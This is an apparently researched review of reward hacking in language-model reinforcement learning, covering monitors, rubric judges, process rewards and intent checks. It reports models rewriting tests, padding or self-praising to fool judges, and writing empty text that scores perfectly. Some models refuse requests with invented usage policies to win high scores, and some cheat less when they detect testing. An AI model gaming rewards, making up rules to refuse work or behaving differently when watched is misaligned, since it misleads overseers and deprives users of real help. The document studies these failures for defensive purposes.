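1. Add two sets of new neurons to a trained model, one to keep and one to delete later.
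2. Let the model attempt tasks with both sets switched on.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt as a hack, update only the neurons that will be deleted. Otherwise, update both sets.
4. After training, delete the second set.

During training, the researchers also had the model practice on separate coding problems with no loophole, using only the neurons they planned to keep. This taught those neurons to work without the others.

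GRAFT was tested on Qwen3-8B with Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game in which a model can rewrite its own test. The monitor detected only one of the three main kinds of hack. Before the deletion, the model used that hack in up to 38 percent of attempts. Afterwards, hacking of every kind was close to zero, and the model's success rate on a version of the game that it couldn't hack was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

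The monitor's verdicts were important to this result. When the researchers instead updated both sets of neurons on every attempt and then deleted the removable set, the model still hacked about 22 percent of the time. The removable neurons seem to have learned a general tendency to cheat, including in ways the monitor couldn't recognize.

GRAFT is a promising fix that doesn't require a perfect verifier or monitor. But its reinforcement learning experiments used simple monitors and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the tendency to reward hack would be as easy to separate from useful skills in a leading model, where planning how to pass a test and planning how to solve a problem may have much in common.

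### Easier tasks

Wong and colleagues also tested training on easier tasks, the remedy proposed in *We need to RL less*. In their coding environment, adding easier problems to the training data reduced hacking, both with and without a monitor.

The rewards in that environment may explain why. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. Suppose every program compiles and the model can honestly solve 35 percent of the problems. An honest attempt then earns 1.55 points on average (3 × 0.35 + 0.5), while a successful hack earns 3.5. If easier problems raise the honest success rate to 70 percent, the average rises to 2.6 points. The hack still earns more, but its advantage falls from 1.95 points to 0.9, and training has more honest successes to reinforce.

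This supports the view that reward hacking can be engineered away, because developers can change the mix of tasks without having to find any loopholes. But the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through a much longer training run.

### Permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit the damage from reward hacking, on the assumption that some hacking will happen. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested it in November 2025 on a model whose reward hacking had led to broader misalignment. According to The Decoder, they changed the instructions during training to explicitly allow hacking.

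The idea is that a model rewarded for cheating against its instructions also learns to disregard them. If the prompt permits the cheating, the model can earn the reward without learning to break rules. In the experiment, permitting the cheating reduced the broader misalignment. RLHF had only partly corrected that misalignment, because the model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when it wrote code.

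Inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that it may hack, changes what the model learns from hacking but does not stop it from hacking during training. The verifier still accepts the hacks, so training still reinforces them. Developers hope the model will learn to hack only when given permission, and will stop when they remove the prompt.

How well this technique works seems to vary. In a separate study summarized on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, models trained on examples of hacking, with prompts that asked for the hacks, didn't learn to hack without being asked. But when Ward and colleagues used it during reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code, some hacking remained after they removed the prompt. The model was also worse at the real task than one trained with GRAFT. In a version of the game where only half the prompts had a loophole, the two methods did equally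 well.

This helps if the main danger is that hacking makes a model untrustworthy in general. It helps less if the developer wants the model to get better at programming, because the model still spends part of its training practicing hacks.

### Less cheating or less visible cheating?

The wide gaps between developers are the best evidence that reward hacking can be engineered away. On Gray Swan's test, Grok 4.7 cheated more than 60 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. The leading companies all appear to use large amounts of outcome-based training, so if it caused the same amount of cheating however careful the developer was, their models should cheat at much more similar rates. The difference between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that a single company can also make substantial progress between versions.

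The companies don't publish enough detail to tell which fix produced these gaps. OpenAI may have better environments, better monitoring or more effective safety training. Safety training could suppress cheating in a finished model even if the model often hacked its rewards during earlier training. That might be good enough for users, but a developer would have to repeat the safety training after every new round of outcome-based training. When AI agents at Anthropic found ways to reduce reward hacking and nine other failures in small models, the company didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

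The persistence of cheating supports the structural view. Models still cheat after at least 18 months of attention from companies with strong reasons to stop it, and AISI found cheating in every model it tested. Low rates can also add up to many incidents. An agent that cheats on 0.8 percent of tasks like Gray Swan's would cheat on 8,000 out of a million. This evidence shows that developers haven't eliminated reward hacking, but it doesn't show that no affordable fix can keep pace with it.

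More seriously, visible cheating may have fallen while reward-seeking has not. In the o3 training run, models increasingly sided with the grader even though OpenAI saw very little successful hacking. METR warned in 2025 that a drop in blatant hacking would require closer checks, and wrote in 2026 that much better behavior in future models could increase its concern. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies.

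Taken too far, this argument would make every result bad news, because even a low rate of reward hacking would count as evidence that models hide it. METR avoids this problem by saying that deep access to a company's internal systems could settle the question, but tests before a model's release can't.

Experiments by peralice provide a little outside evidence. When the prompt for one honeypot task included a line saying that it measured agents' behavior, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 may therefore behave better when it detects that it is being checked, which would make its low rates on public tests less reassuring. The added line could also have served as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, in which case Fable 5.2 was simply following instructions better. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated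 much less than Fable 5.1. The results come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

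## Do rubric rewards reduce gaming or move it to the judge?

No program can check whether medical advice is sound or an essay is persuasive. For such tasks, developers increasingly use rubric rewards, in which a judge model checks each response against a list of written criteria. A rubric covers more of what people want than a single test or an overall rating, so it should leave less room for gaming. In experiments, rubrics have usually improved models more than overall ratings did. But models have also learned to get credit for criteria they didn't meet, and sometimes to meet the criteria while giving worse answers.

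### From criteria to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a recipe that much later work builds on:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a good reference answer, then writes criteria for that question. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria.
2. The same model labels each criterion essential, important, optional, or a pitfall to avoid. These labels become weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
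3. The policy answers the question 16 times. For each answer, a judge model marks every criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0).
4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met: r = Σ w·c / Σ w.

Experts can also write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench. RLVR is equivalent to using a rubric with one criterion, such as "the final answer is correct".

Suppose a patient asks how much of a drug to take. The rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for warning about a condition that makes the drug unsafe, and 2 for clarity. A clear answer with the correct dose but no warning scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. Another answer clearly lists every plausible dose and includes the warning. A lenient judge finds the correct dose in the list and awards 1.0, although the patient still doesn't know how much to take.

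A fourth criterion, "recommends a single dose", with a weight of 4, would catch this trick.

| Answer | Original score | Score with the fourth criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, no contraindication | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Every plausible dose, with the contraindication | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| One dose for most adults and a lower one for kidney disease, with the contraindication | 1.00 | 0.71 |

But the new criterion also penalizes the careful answer in the last row, which now scores below an answer that leaves out a safety warning. A model trained on this rubric might learn to drop useful distinctions. Changing the criterion to "makes clear which dose applies to this patient" would help, but the judge would need more medical knowledge to check it.

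The judge can read the whole rubric and give the answer one rating from 1 to 10, instead of marking each criterion separately. Developers then rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. This lets the judge mark down a useless list of doses even if no criterion mentions it, but developers can no longer see which criteria earned the reward.

### How much rubrics helped

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. Training worked best when the judge used the rubric to give each answer one overall rating. Compared with training on ratings made without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test.

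A smaller experiment, with 3,500 medical questions, separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

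A reference answer and a rubric each produced about two-thirds of the largest gain when used alone, so the checklist format and good information about the correct answer both seem to help.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both during training and on HealthBench, so a model that had learned to fool it would have scored well. The improvement was much smaller on GPQA, which doesn't have this problem because its questions have known answers.

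Human raters have confirmed some gains from rubric training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on science rubrics with a judge built from Qwen3-1.7B. The model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643, and raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred the trained model's answers in 72 of 100 comparisons. Rubrics can also supplement verifiers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that used verifiable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and got better results than with either alone.

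More recent systems try to make the judge's marks more reliable. *RAR^2* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge mark every criterion five times, then drops a criterion from the reward unless the differences between answers are probably at least as large as the noise left in the averaged marks. On HealthBench, unstable criteria made up more than 40 percent of the training signal. Compared with averaging the five marks and keeping every criterion, the filter raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 69.7 to 74.3 and added less than 3 percent to the training time.

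This filter removes noise, but it can't detect an error that the judge makes every time. A judge that accepts the list of doses on all five readings looks perfectly reliable. Yin and colleagues also found that making the judge less random lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15 percent, so consistency is not good evidence of accuracy.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a rubric reward can fail. In verifier failure, the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet. In rubric-design failure, the judge applies the criteria correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important.

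To measure verifier failure, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria the model had just begun to get credit for. They counted a credit as wrong if three stronger judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't grow.

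The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partial answers (36 percent).** The criterion required several things, and the judge accepted only some of them.
- **Unstated content (35 percent).** The judge inferred a claim or explanation that the answer never gave.
- **Loose matching (29 percent).** The answer was on the right topic, or mentioned a related idea, but didn't make the required point.

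The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that the errors come from the general difficulty of checking written criteria, not from the quirks of one judge.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw the same pattern on questions unlike the model's training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to HealthBench-Hard. The training judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while Claude's peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then declined. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Strictness alone would lower a judge's scores throughout, so it can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

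In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a rubric judge to see which ones a model would find. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Qwen3-4B exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The researchers think the other two features were too rare for the model to find in the time available. The model exploited the bonus sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Similarly, in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, trigger phrases that accompanied correct arithmetic survived training. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bonus.

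### When better marks mean worse answers

A strong judge doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those of the original model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions, but when the same judges were asked about general quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent.

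On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the mix of criteria is responsible. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 percent went to avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The result fits Wang and Huang's theorem that training neglects unmeasured qualities, though the data show only a correlation between these criteria and the decline.

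*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum. The paper trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. The model's score for "coverage", based on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score for "appropriateness", based on physicians' separate criteria for whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in text.

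The researchers could see this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a simple paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore raise its reward by dropping the key advice and naming one more relevant item.

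One of Gunjal and colleagues' published rubrics has the same weakness. It grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 to avoid overcorrection. With the weights from the training recipe, even a judge that made no mistakes could give 2.0 of 5.3 points, or 38 percent, to an answer that recommends all 780 units at once but does the arithmetic correctly, uses the patient's data and explains the acidosis.

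Training on a rubric seems to make answers worse in some subjects but not others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also had two judges from different companies compare the trained and untrained models without using a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in writing and dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model 1 percent of the time and the other preferred it 90 percent of the time, which is a good reason not to treat any one judge's opinion as the truth.

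### Stronger judges

Switching to a stronger judge is the simplest defense, and it reduces both kinds of failure. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free ratings, training with the weaker judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the stronger judge, the declines were 0.95 and 0.31. However, Yang and colleagues estimate that their strong judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could afford it only for occasional checks.

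A stronger judge can also hide gaming. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with judges that either gave a score immediately or reasoned first. Both kinds of judge had learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which also served as the final grader. Models trained with the immediate judges showed the familiar pattern of rising scores from the training judge and falling scores from the final grader. Giving those judges rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B didn't solve the problem.

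Models trained with the reasoning judges learned to earn very high final scores by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. These responses scored highly with both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, which grades the public benchmark Arena-Hard. A model with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of that benchmark's creative-writing comparisons. GPT-OSS-120B is the same model that kept wrong credits steady in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. The judges in Liu and colleagues' main experiments gave one overall score instead of marking separate criteria, which may have made them easier to exploit. Still, the result shows that a judge can seem reliable early in training and be exploited after the model has trained for longer.

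A group of judges, like the ensembles of the RLHF era, helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge changes the trained model even when the rubric stays the same, and it uses a group of judges as the reward. But a study cited in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth only about two independent votes.

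Developers may also be able to stop training before the damage starts. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without it. This gap narrowed as the model learned the rubric. In all four runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. The training reward could not serve as a warning with the weaker judge, because it was still rising when training ended.

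### Vetoes and grouped criteria

A weighted sum lets a model offset a serious failure with easy points elsewhere. A veto prevents this by canceling the reward. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria against particular hacks during training and sets the whole score to zero if an answer violates any of them. In the drug example, a veto on listing doses without choosing one would cut the dose list's score from 1.0 to zero.

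A judge's mistake also does more harm. If the judge misread the careful answer about kidney disease as an indecisive list, that answer would get no reward either. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a milder veto for image generation, which cancels a positive reward when a check detects a known exploit. Passing the check adds nothing to the reward, so training doesn't push the model to do more than pass. Either kind of veto can catch only hacks that someone has already described.

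*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training, recommends a similar gate for combining rewards. The model being trained had learned to increase its reward for desirable behavior while its answers got worse. The hacking stopped once the model earned that reward only for correct answers, and the guide advises against adjusting the reward weights to fix such a problem. But the gate works only if the model is correct reasonably often. If the model almost always fails a task, the gate blocks nearly all of the reward for good behavior, and the model has little to learn from.

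*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. If the dose and the contraindication form a group worth 8 points, the clear answer with the correct dose but no contraindication drops from 0.7 to 0.2. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points. With this method, coverage was 35.0, compared with 32.1 under the weighted sum, and appropriateness was 36.8, compared with 26.0.

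Grouping the same criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and scoring the whole list with one judgment recovered almost 40 percent. Shortening the answers by 42 percent made no difference. These comparisons are good evidence that the weighted sum was part of the problem. But even the full method left appropriateness well below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model got that score with cautious answers that missed most of the detailed criteria, so some of the decline may have come from saying more.

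The strictest rubric reward could give credit only when a response meets every criterion. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that under this rule the best of the leading models passed only 40.4 percent of the paper's instruction-following tasks. A weaker model might almost never earn such a reward without hacking, and in earlier experiments hacks tended to spread when legitimate success was rare.

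### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric gives the model a fixed target. Yang and colleagues note that general criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so a model that opens every answer with a tidy summary can earn the same points repeatedly. They therefore leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. This raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Scores still declined, but more slowly, with the 8-billion-parameter science model losing 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5.

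Other methods rewrite the criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises their wording and weights during training, and also checks that the content earning credit is supported. Freezing the wording and weights lowered the model's score on HealthBench-Hard by 3.17 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses adversarial tests to repair rubrics before training starts. On one model, a rival method won more comparisons before controlling for length and style, but fell behind afterward. This is indirect evidence that repairing the rubric reduced a common form of gaming.

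Revising the rubric can help with hacks that nobody anticipated, as long as whoever revises it notices them. If the judge that missed a hack also writes the new criteria, it may miss the hack again.

### Do more criteria leave less to game?

A new criterion reduces the unmeasured part of quality only if it separates better answers from worse ones, and many don't. *RuACT* (2026) found that when a model was trained on medical questions, answers to the same question all met a criterion in 36 percent of cases and all failed it in another 25 percent. The model learned nothing from either kind of case, so a rubric with ten criteria effectively had about four. In 71 percent of the cases where every answer passed, a more fine-grained judge still found differences in quality.

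The few direct comparisons suggest that extra criteria help only up to a point. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 34.9 on HealthBench with only the essential criteria and 37.2 with all of them. Removing just the pitfall criteria made no difference, perhaps because a model writing a rubric is bad at predicting which mistakes will matter. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) used rubrics to improve the software around an AI agent, without training the agent. On new tasks, the agent scored 53.7 with a selected set of criteria and 49.0 with the full pool. It scored 45.8 with no rubric and 44.4 with one that never changed.

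More criteria also give the judge more chances to be wrong, but this doesn't necessarily increase the reward a model can get by gaming. If a model can fool the judge on one in ten equally weighted criteria, it can game 10 percent of the reward whether the rubric has 10 criteria or 30. That share grows if the added criteria are harder to judge than the original ones, and the missing criteria probably are. The judge can easily check that an answer mentions a contraindication, but it must understand the whole answer to check that nothing in it is false or irrelevant.

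*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the easier kind of check on a task where the true score could be computed exactly. The model had to give the reasons for a security decision. When the reward did not penalize irrelevant reasons, the model padded its answers, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the reward reached 0.940. The padding is the same problem as the list of doses, and adding more "mentions X" criteria would not have caught it.

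The first few criteria therefore probably reduce the unmeasured part of quality more than they add ways to fool the judge, at least when the judge is strong. The evidence suggests the opposite for the longer lists of things to include that developers now generate automatically. None of these experiments varied only the number of criteria and then asked people to compare the answers, so nobody knows how many criteria a rubric can have before adding more does more harm than good. Until someone finds out, developers have better reasons to improve the judge, group criteria that must be met together and penalize padding than to lengthen their rubrics.

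## Do process and intent judgments close the gap that outcome rewards leave?

Process and intent judgments close part of the gap. An outcome reward can give a lucky guess the same score as a real solution, and an empty answer in the right format the same score as a useful one. Process rewards help catch lucky guesses by scoring the steps or reasons behind a result, and intent judgments help catch empty answers by checking whether a response serves the purpose of the request. In experiments, both reduced gaming when they were accurate, but models learned to exploit lenient judgments and sometimes ended up worse than before training.

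### Scoring the steps of a solution

A model can answer a math problem by trying numbers until one fits, without working out why it is right. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome-based training encourages this, because guessing and checking gets more reward than giving up, and an answer found by search gets the same reward as a derived one. The paper suggests penalizing the process as well as the outcome, but leaves the controlled training experiment to later work.

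*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, is the best-known attempt to score the process. The researchers had people mark the steps of 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. They then trained a process reward model on these 800,000 labels to estimate the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 95 percent each give a score of 0.60, and lowering one step to 20 percent cuts the score to 0.13.

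Lightman and colleagues generated many solutions to each of 500 math problems and kept the one their process reward model scored highest, which was correct 78.2 percent of the time. On recent science and math exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers. But they deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Their results show that a process reward model can rank ordinary solutions well, which is easier than scoring solutions accurately when a policy is trained to maximize those scores.

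DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the company's reasons: general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, checking an intermediate step is difficult, and a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining. DeepSeek kept one simple reward for the reasoning itself, the share of words in the intended language. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

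In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy would learn to hack a process reward model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME math contest problems, with the reward model's scores as the only reward. They tried two process reward models, which failed in different ways.

The first, from Skywork, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used its score after the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4 percent. They then had the policy's solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics, and the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so 43 percent of the gain from training had come from style.

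The second, from Qwen, looks for the first mistake, so the researchers used the lowest score of any step as the reward. Within 100 training steps the policy had a perfect reward and an accuracy of zero. It wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mistake. The Qwen model had earlier resisted a direct attack, but that resistance was a poor guide to how it would hold up in training. In the direct attack, the researchers searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The attack raised the score given by the smaller Skywork model from 0.237 to 0.954 but failed against Qwen's.

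This was a harsh test because the policy could solve almost none of the problems honestly, and policies tend to learn hacks under those conditions. An outcome reward would also have given the empty sentence no credit. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of reward.

DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning in November 2025, for mathematical proofs, where checking a final answer isn't enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier trained to find flaws in proofs and a second check on whether those flaws are real. Training alternates between improving the verifier and improving the model that writes the proofs, the kind of repeated retraining DeepSeek had wanted to avoid with R1. The resulting model did well on competition mathematics.

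### A process reward without errors

Researchers usually can't tell how much of a process reward's failure comes from its errors, because nobody can compute the true score. Arunkumar and colleagues found a task where a program can compute it. The task uses access-control policies, which are ordered lists of rules that allow or block an action, such as an AI agent's use of a tool. Their policies depend on ten features, including the user's role and the target of the action, which can combine in 124,416 ways. A program can check all of them, so it can work out exactly which features determine a decision.

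The model had to state the decision and cite the features responsible. Its true score, which the researchers call faithfulness, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), minus penalties for a wrong decision or excessive length. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of the features in a sufficient reason that the model cited.

Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three features scores 1. An explanation that also cites five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.55. A more lenient reward might check only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, which would give both explanations full marks.

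The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact reward and several degraded versions, then measured its true score on policies it hadn't seen. The starting score was 0.731. Where the table shows two figures, they come from two runs.

| Reward used in training | True score afterward |
|---|---|
| Exact process reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Are the cited features enough to settle the decision? | 0.667, 0.639 |
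| Recall only, with no penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Is the decision correct? (outcome only) | 0.714 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Exact, but misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact, but one rule of the policy is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model reads the explanation | 0.865 |

The exact reward raised the score to a mean of 0.871. The sufficiency reward led to the padding mentioned earlier. In its first run, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and the reported score reached 0.940. The explanations used slightly fewer words, so a length penalty would probably have missed the hack.

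The outcome-only reward wasn't hacked in this way. Almost every attempt stated the right decision from the start, so all the attempts in a group earned the same reward. As a result, 137 of the 150 training steps gave no learning signal, and the true score barely changed.

Heavy random noise did about as much harm as leniency, but it was easier to notice. With 15 percent noise, the scores were lower than the model deserved, so the run would have looked bad to a developer, while the lenient reward would have made it look nearly perfect. The missing rule did little damage because training compares attempts with one another, and a reward can rank attempts correctly even when its scores are wrong.

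### Predicting the failure before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also audited the rewards before training. They wrote explanations whose true scores they knew, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, and checked how often each reward preferred the worse of two. This "selection error" was 0.504 for the outcome-only reward, about chance, and 0.208 for the sufficiency reward. The audit also measured whether a reward was too generous or too harsh on average. The audit results, together with how often all attempts earned the same reward in a short trial run, predicted whether training would lead to padding, stall, lose quality to noise or go well.

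The language-model judge was a good test of the audit. Its scores were too generous at the start of training, so the researchers informally expected hacking. But the audit found that the judge ranked explanations well, and the run trained with it matched the runs that used the exact reward, though this was only a single run.

In the original experiments, the loss in true score was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of training steps that taught the model anything. The multiplier was 1.81 for generous rewards and 0.77 for harsh ones. If the selection error were 0.2 and 60 percent of steps taught the model something, the loss would be about 0.22 with a generous reward and 0.09 with a harsh one.

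Those numbers shouldn't be applied elsewhere. When the researchers repeated the work with different software and two models of similar size, the sufficiency reward lowered scores in all ten runs, clearly in seven, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. None of the explanations they tested, including numerical precision and longer training, accounted for the difference. One model was barely harmed when it started with a score of 0.672 but lost 0.087 when further preparation raised its starting score to 0.764. This is limited evidence that more competent models exploit a flawed reward more.

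The models also had no more than about 4 billion parameters, and all the runs used one training recipe. When the researchers tested the models on real public policies, the padding persisted, but the hacked model got the highest overall score of any version because citing nearly everything happens to score well on those policies. They also trained models on the real policies, but these were too easy to measure any damage.

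### Following the constraint and ignoring the request

Intent judgments have been tested most clearly in instruction following, where a request often comes with a constraint that a program can check. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets. A model can pass the bracket check by returning the word "title" inside them. In an example from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), the prompt contained a word problem about a flower shop's prices and required certain keywords in the answer. The trained model simply repeated the keywords over and over.

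Guo and colleagues added a language model that infers what the user wants and judges whether the response provides it. The policy earns a reward only if its response passes both this intent check and the ordinary verifier. To measure hacking, they used trap instructions designed to elicit four known tricks, such as copying a placeholder. They kept these traps out of training, so the policy was never rewarded for avoiding them.

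The intent check reduced the hacking rate from 14.53 to 7.60 percent. When scripts were the only verifier, the rate climbed as high as 66 percent during training. A judge with 7 billion parameters worked nearly as well as one with 32 billion. This is good evidence that even a modest second check helps, but the traps can detect only the four tricks that the researchers had already seen.

Pyatkin and colleagues instead added a reward model trained on human preferences. A response that satisfied the constraint earned 1 extra point if its score from the reward model was above a threshold, and lost half a point if it wasn't. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model on familiar constraints (IFEval), new constraints (IFBench) and general answer quality (AlpacaEval 2).

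| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference model restored most of the lost answer quality but erased about three-quarters of the improvement on new constraints. Some of that improvement may not have been worth keeping, since IFBench counts a keyword list as a success. The two runs also used somewhat different training settings.

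### An intent signal without a judge

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in leading models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an answer, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. Judges scored that answer 2 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for its answer to the same request without the constraint.

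Their remedy, CALIF, needs no judge. It relies on the fact that a sensible answer to a request is one the original model would find fairly likely, even if nobody had mentioned the constraint. A bare list of numbers is not. The method works as follows:

1. Before training, the original model answers each request twice, once with the constraint and once without it.
2. The original model then rates how likely each answer is as a response to the request alone, using the average log-probability per token. The two ratings usually form a lower and an upper bound.
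3. During training, a response that satisfies at least one constraint earns a bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood falls between the bounds.
4. Below the lower bound, the response keeps its verifier reward but gets no bonus. Above the upper bound, it earns nothing.

Yoon and colleagues included the upper bound because a simpler version failed. When they rewarded likelihood directly, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10, slightly worse than with the verifier alone.

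With both bounds, the results were much better. These are averages over five model setups, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Verifier only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF also beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on other instruction-following tests, while training with the verifier alone did so in 14. When a 30-billion-parameter judge replaced the likelihood bonus, answer quality was slightly higher but the models satisfied fewer constraints.

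The bonus matters even though a good answer earns only 1.1 and an empty one that passes earns 1.0, because group relative policy optimization divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. If all eight attempts pass and four get the bonus, the good answers have an advantage of +1 and the empty ones −1. The bonus therefore matters most once the model has learned to satisfy the constraint.

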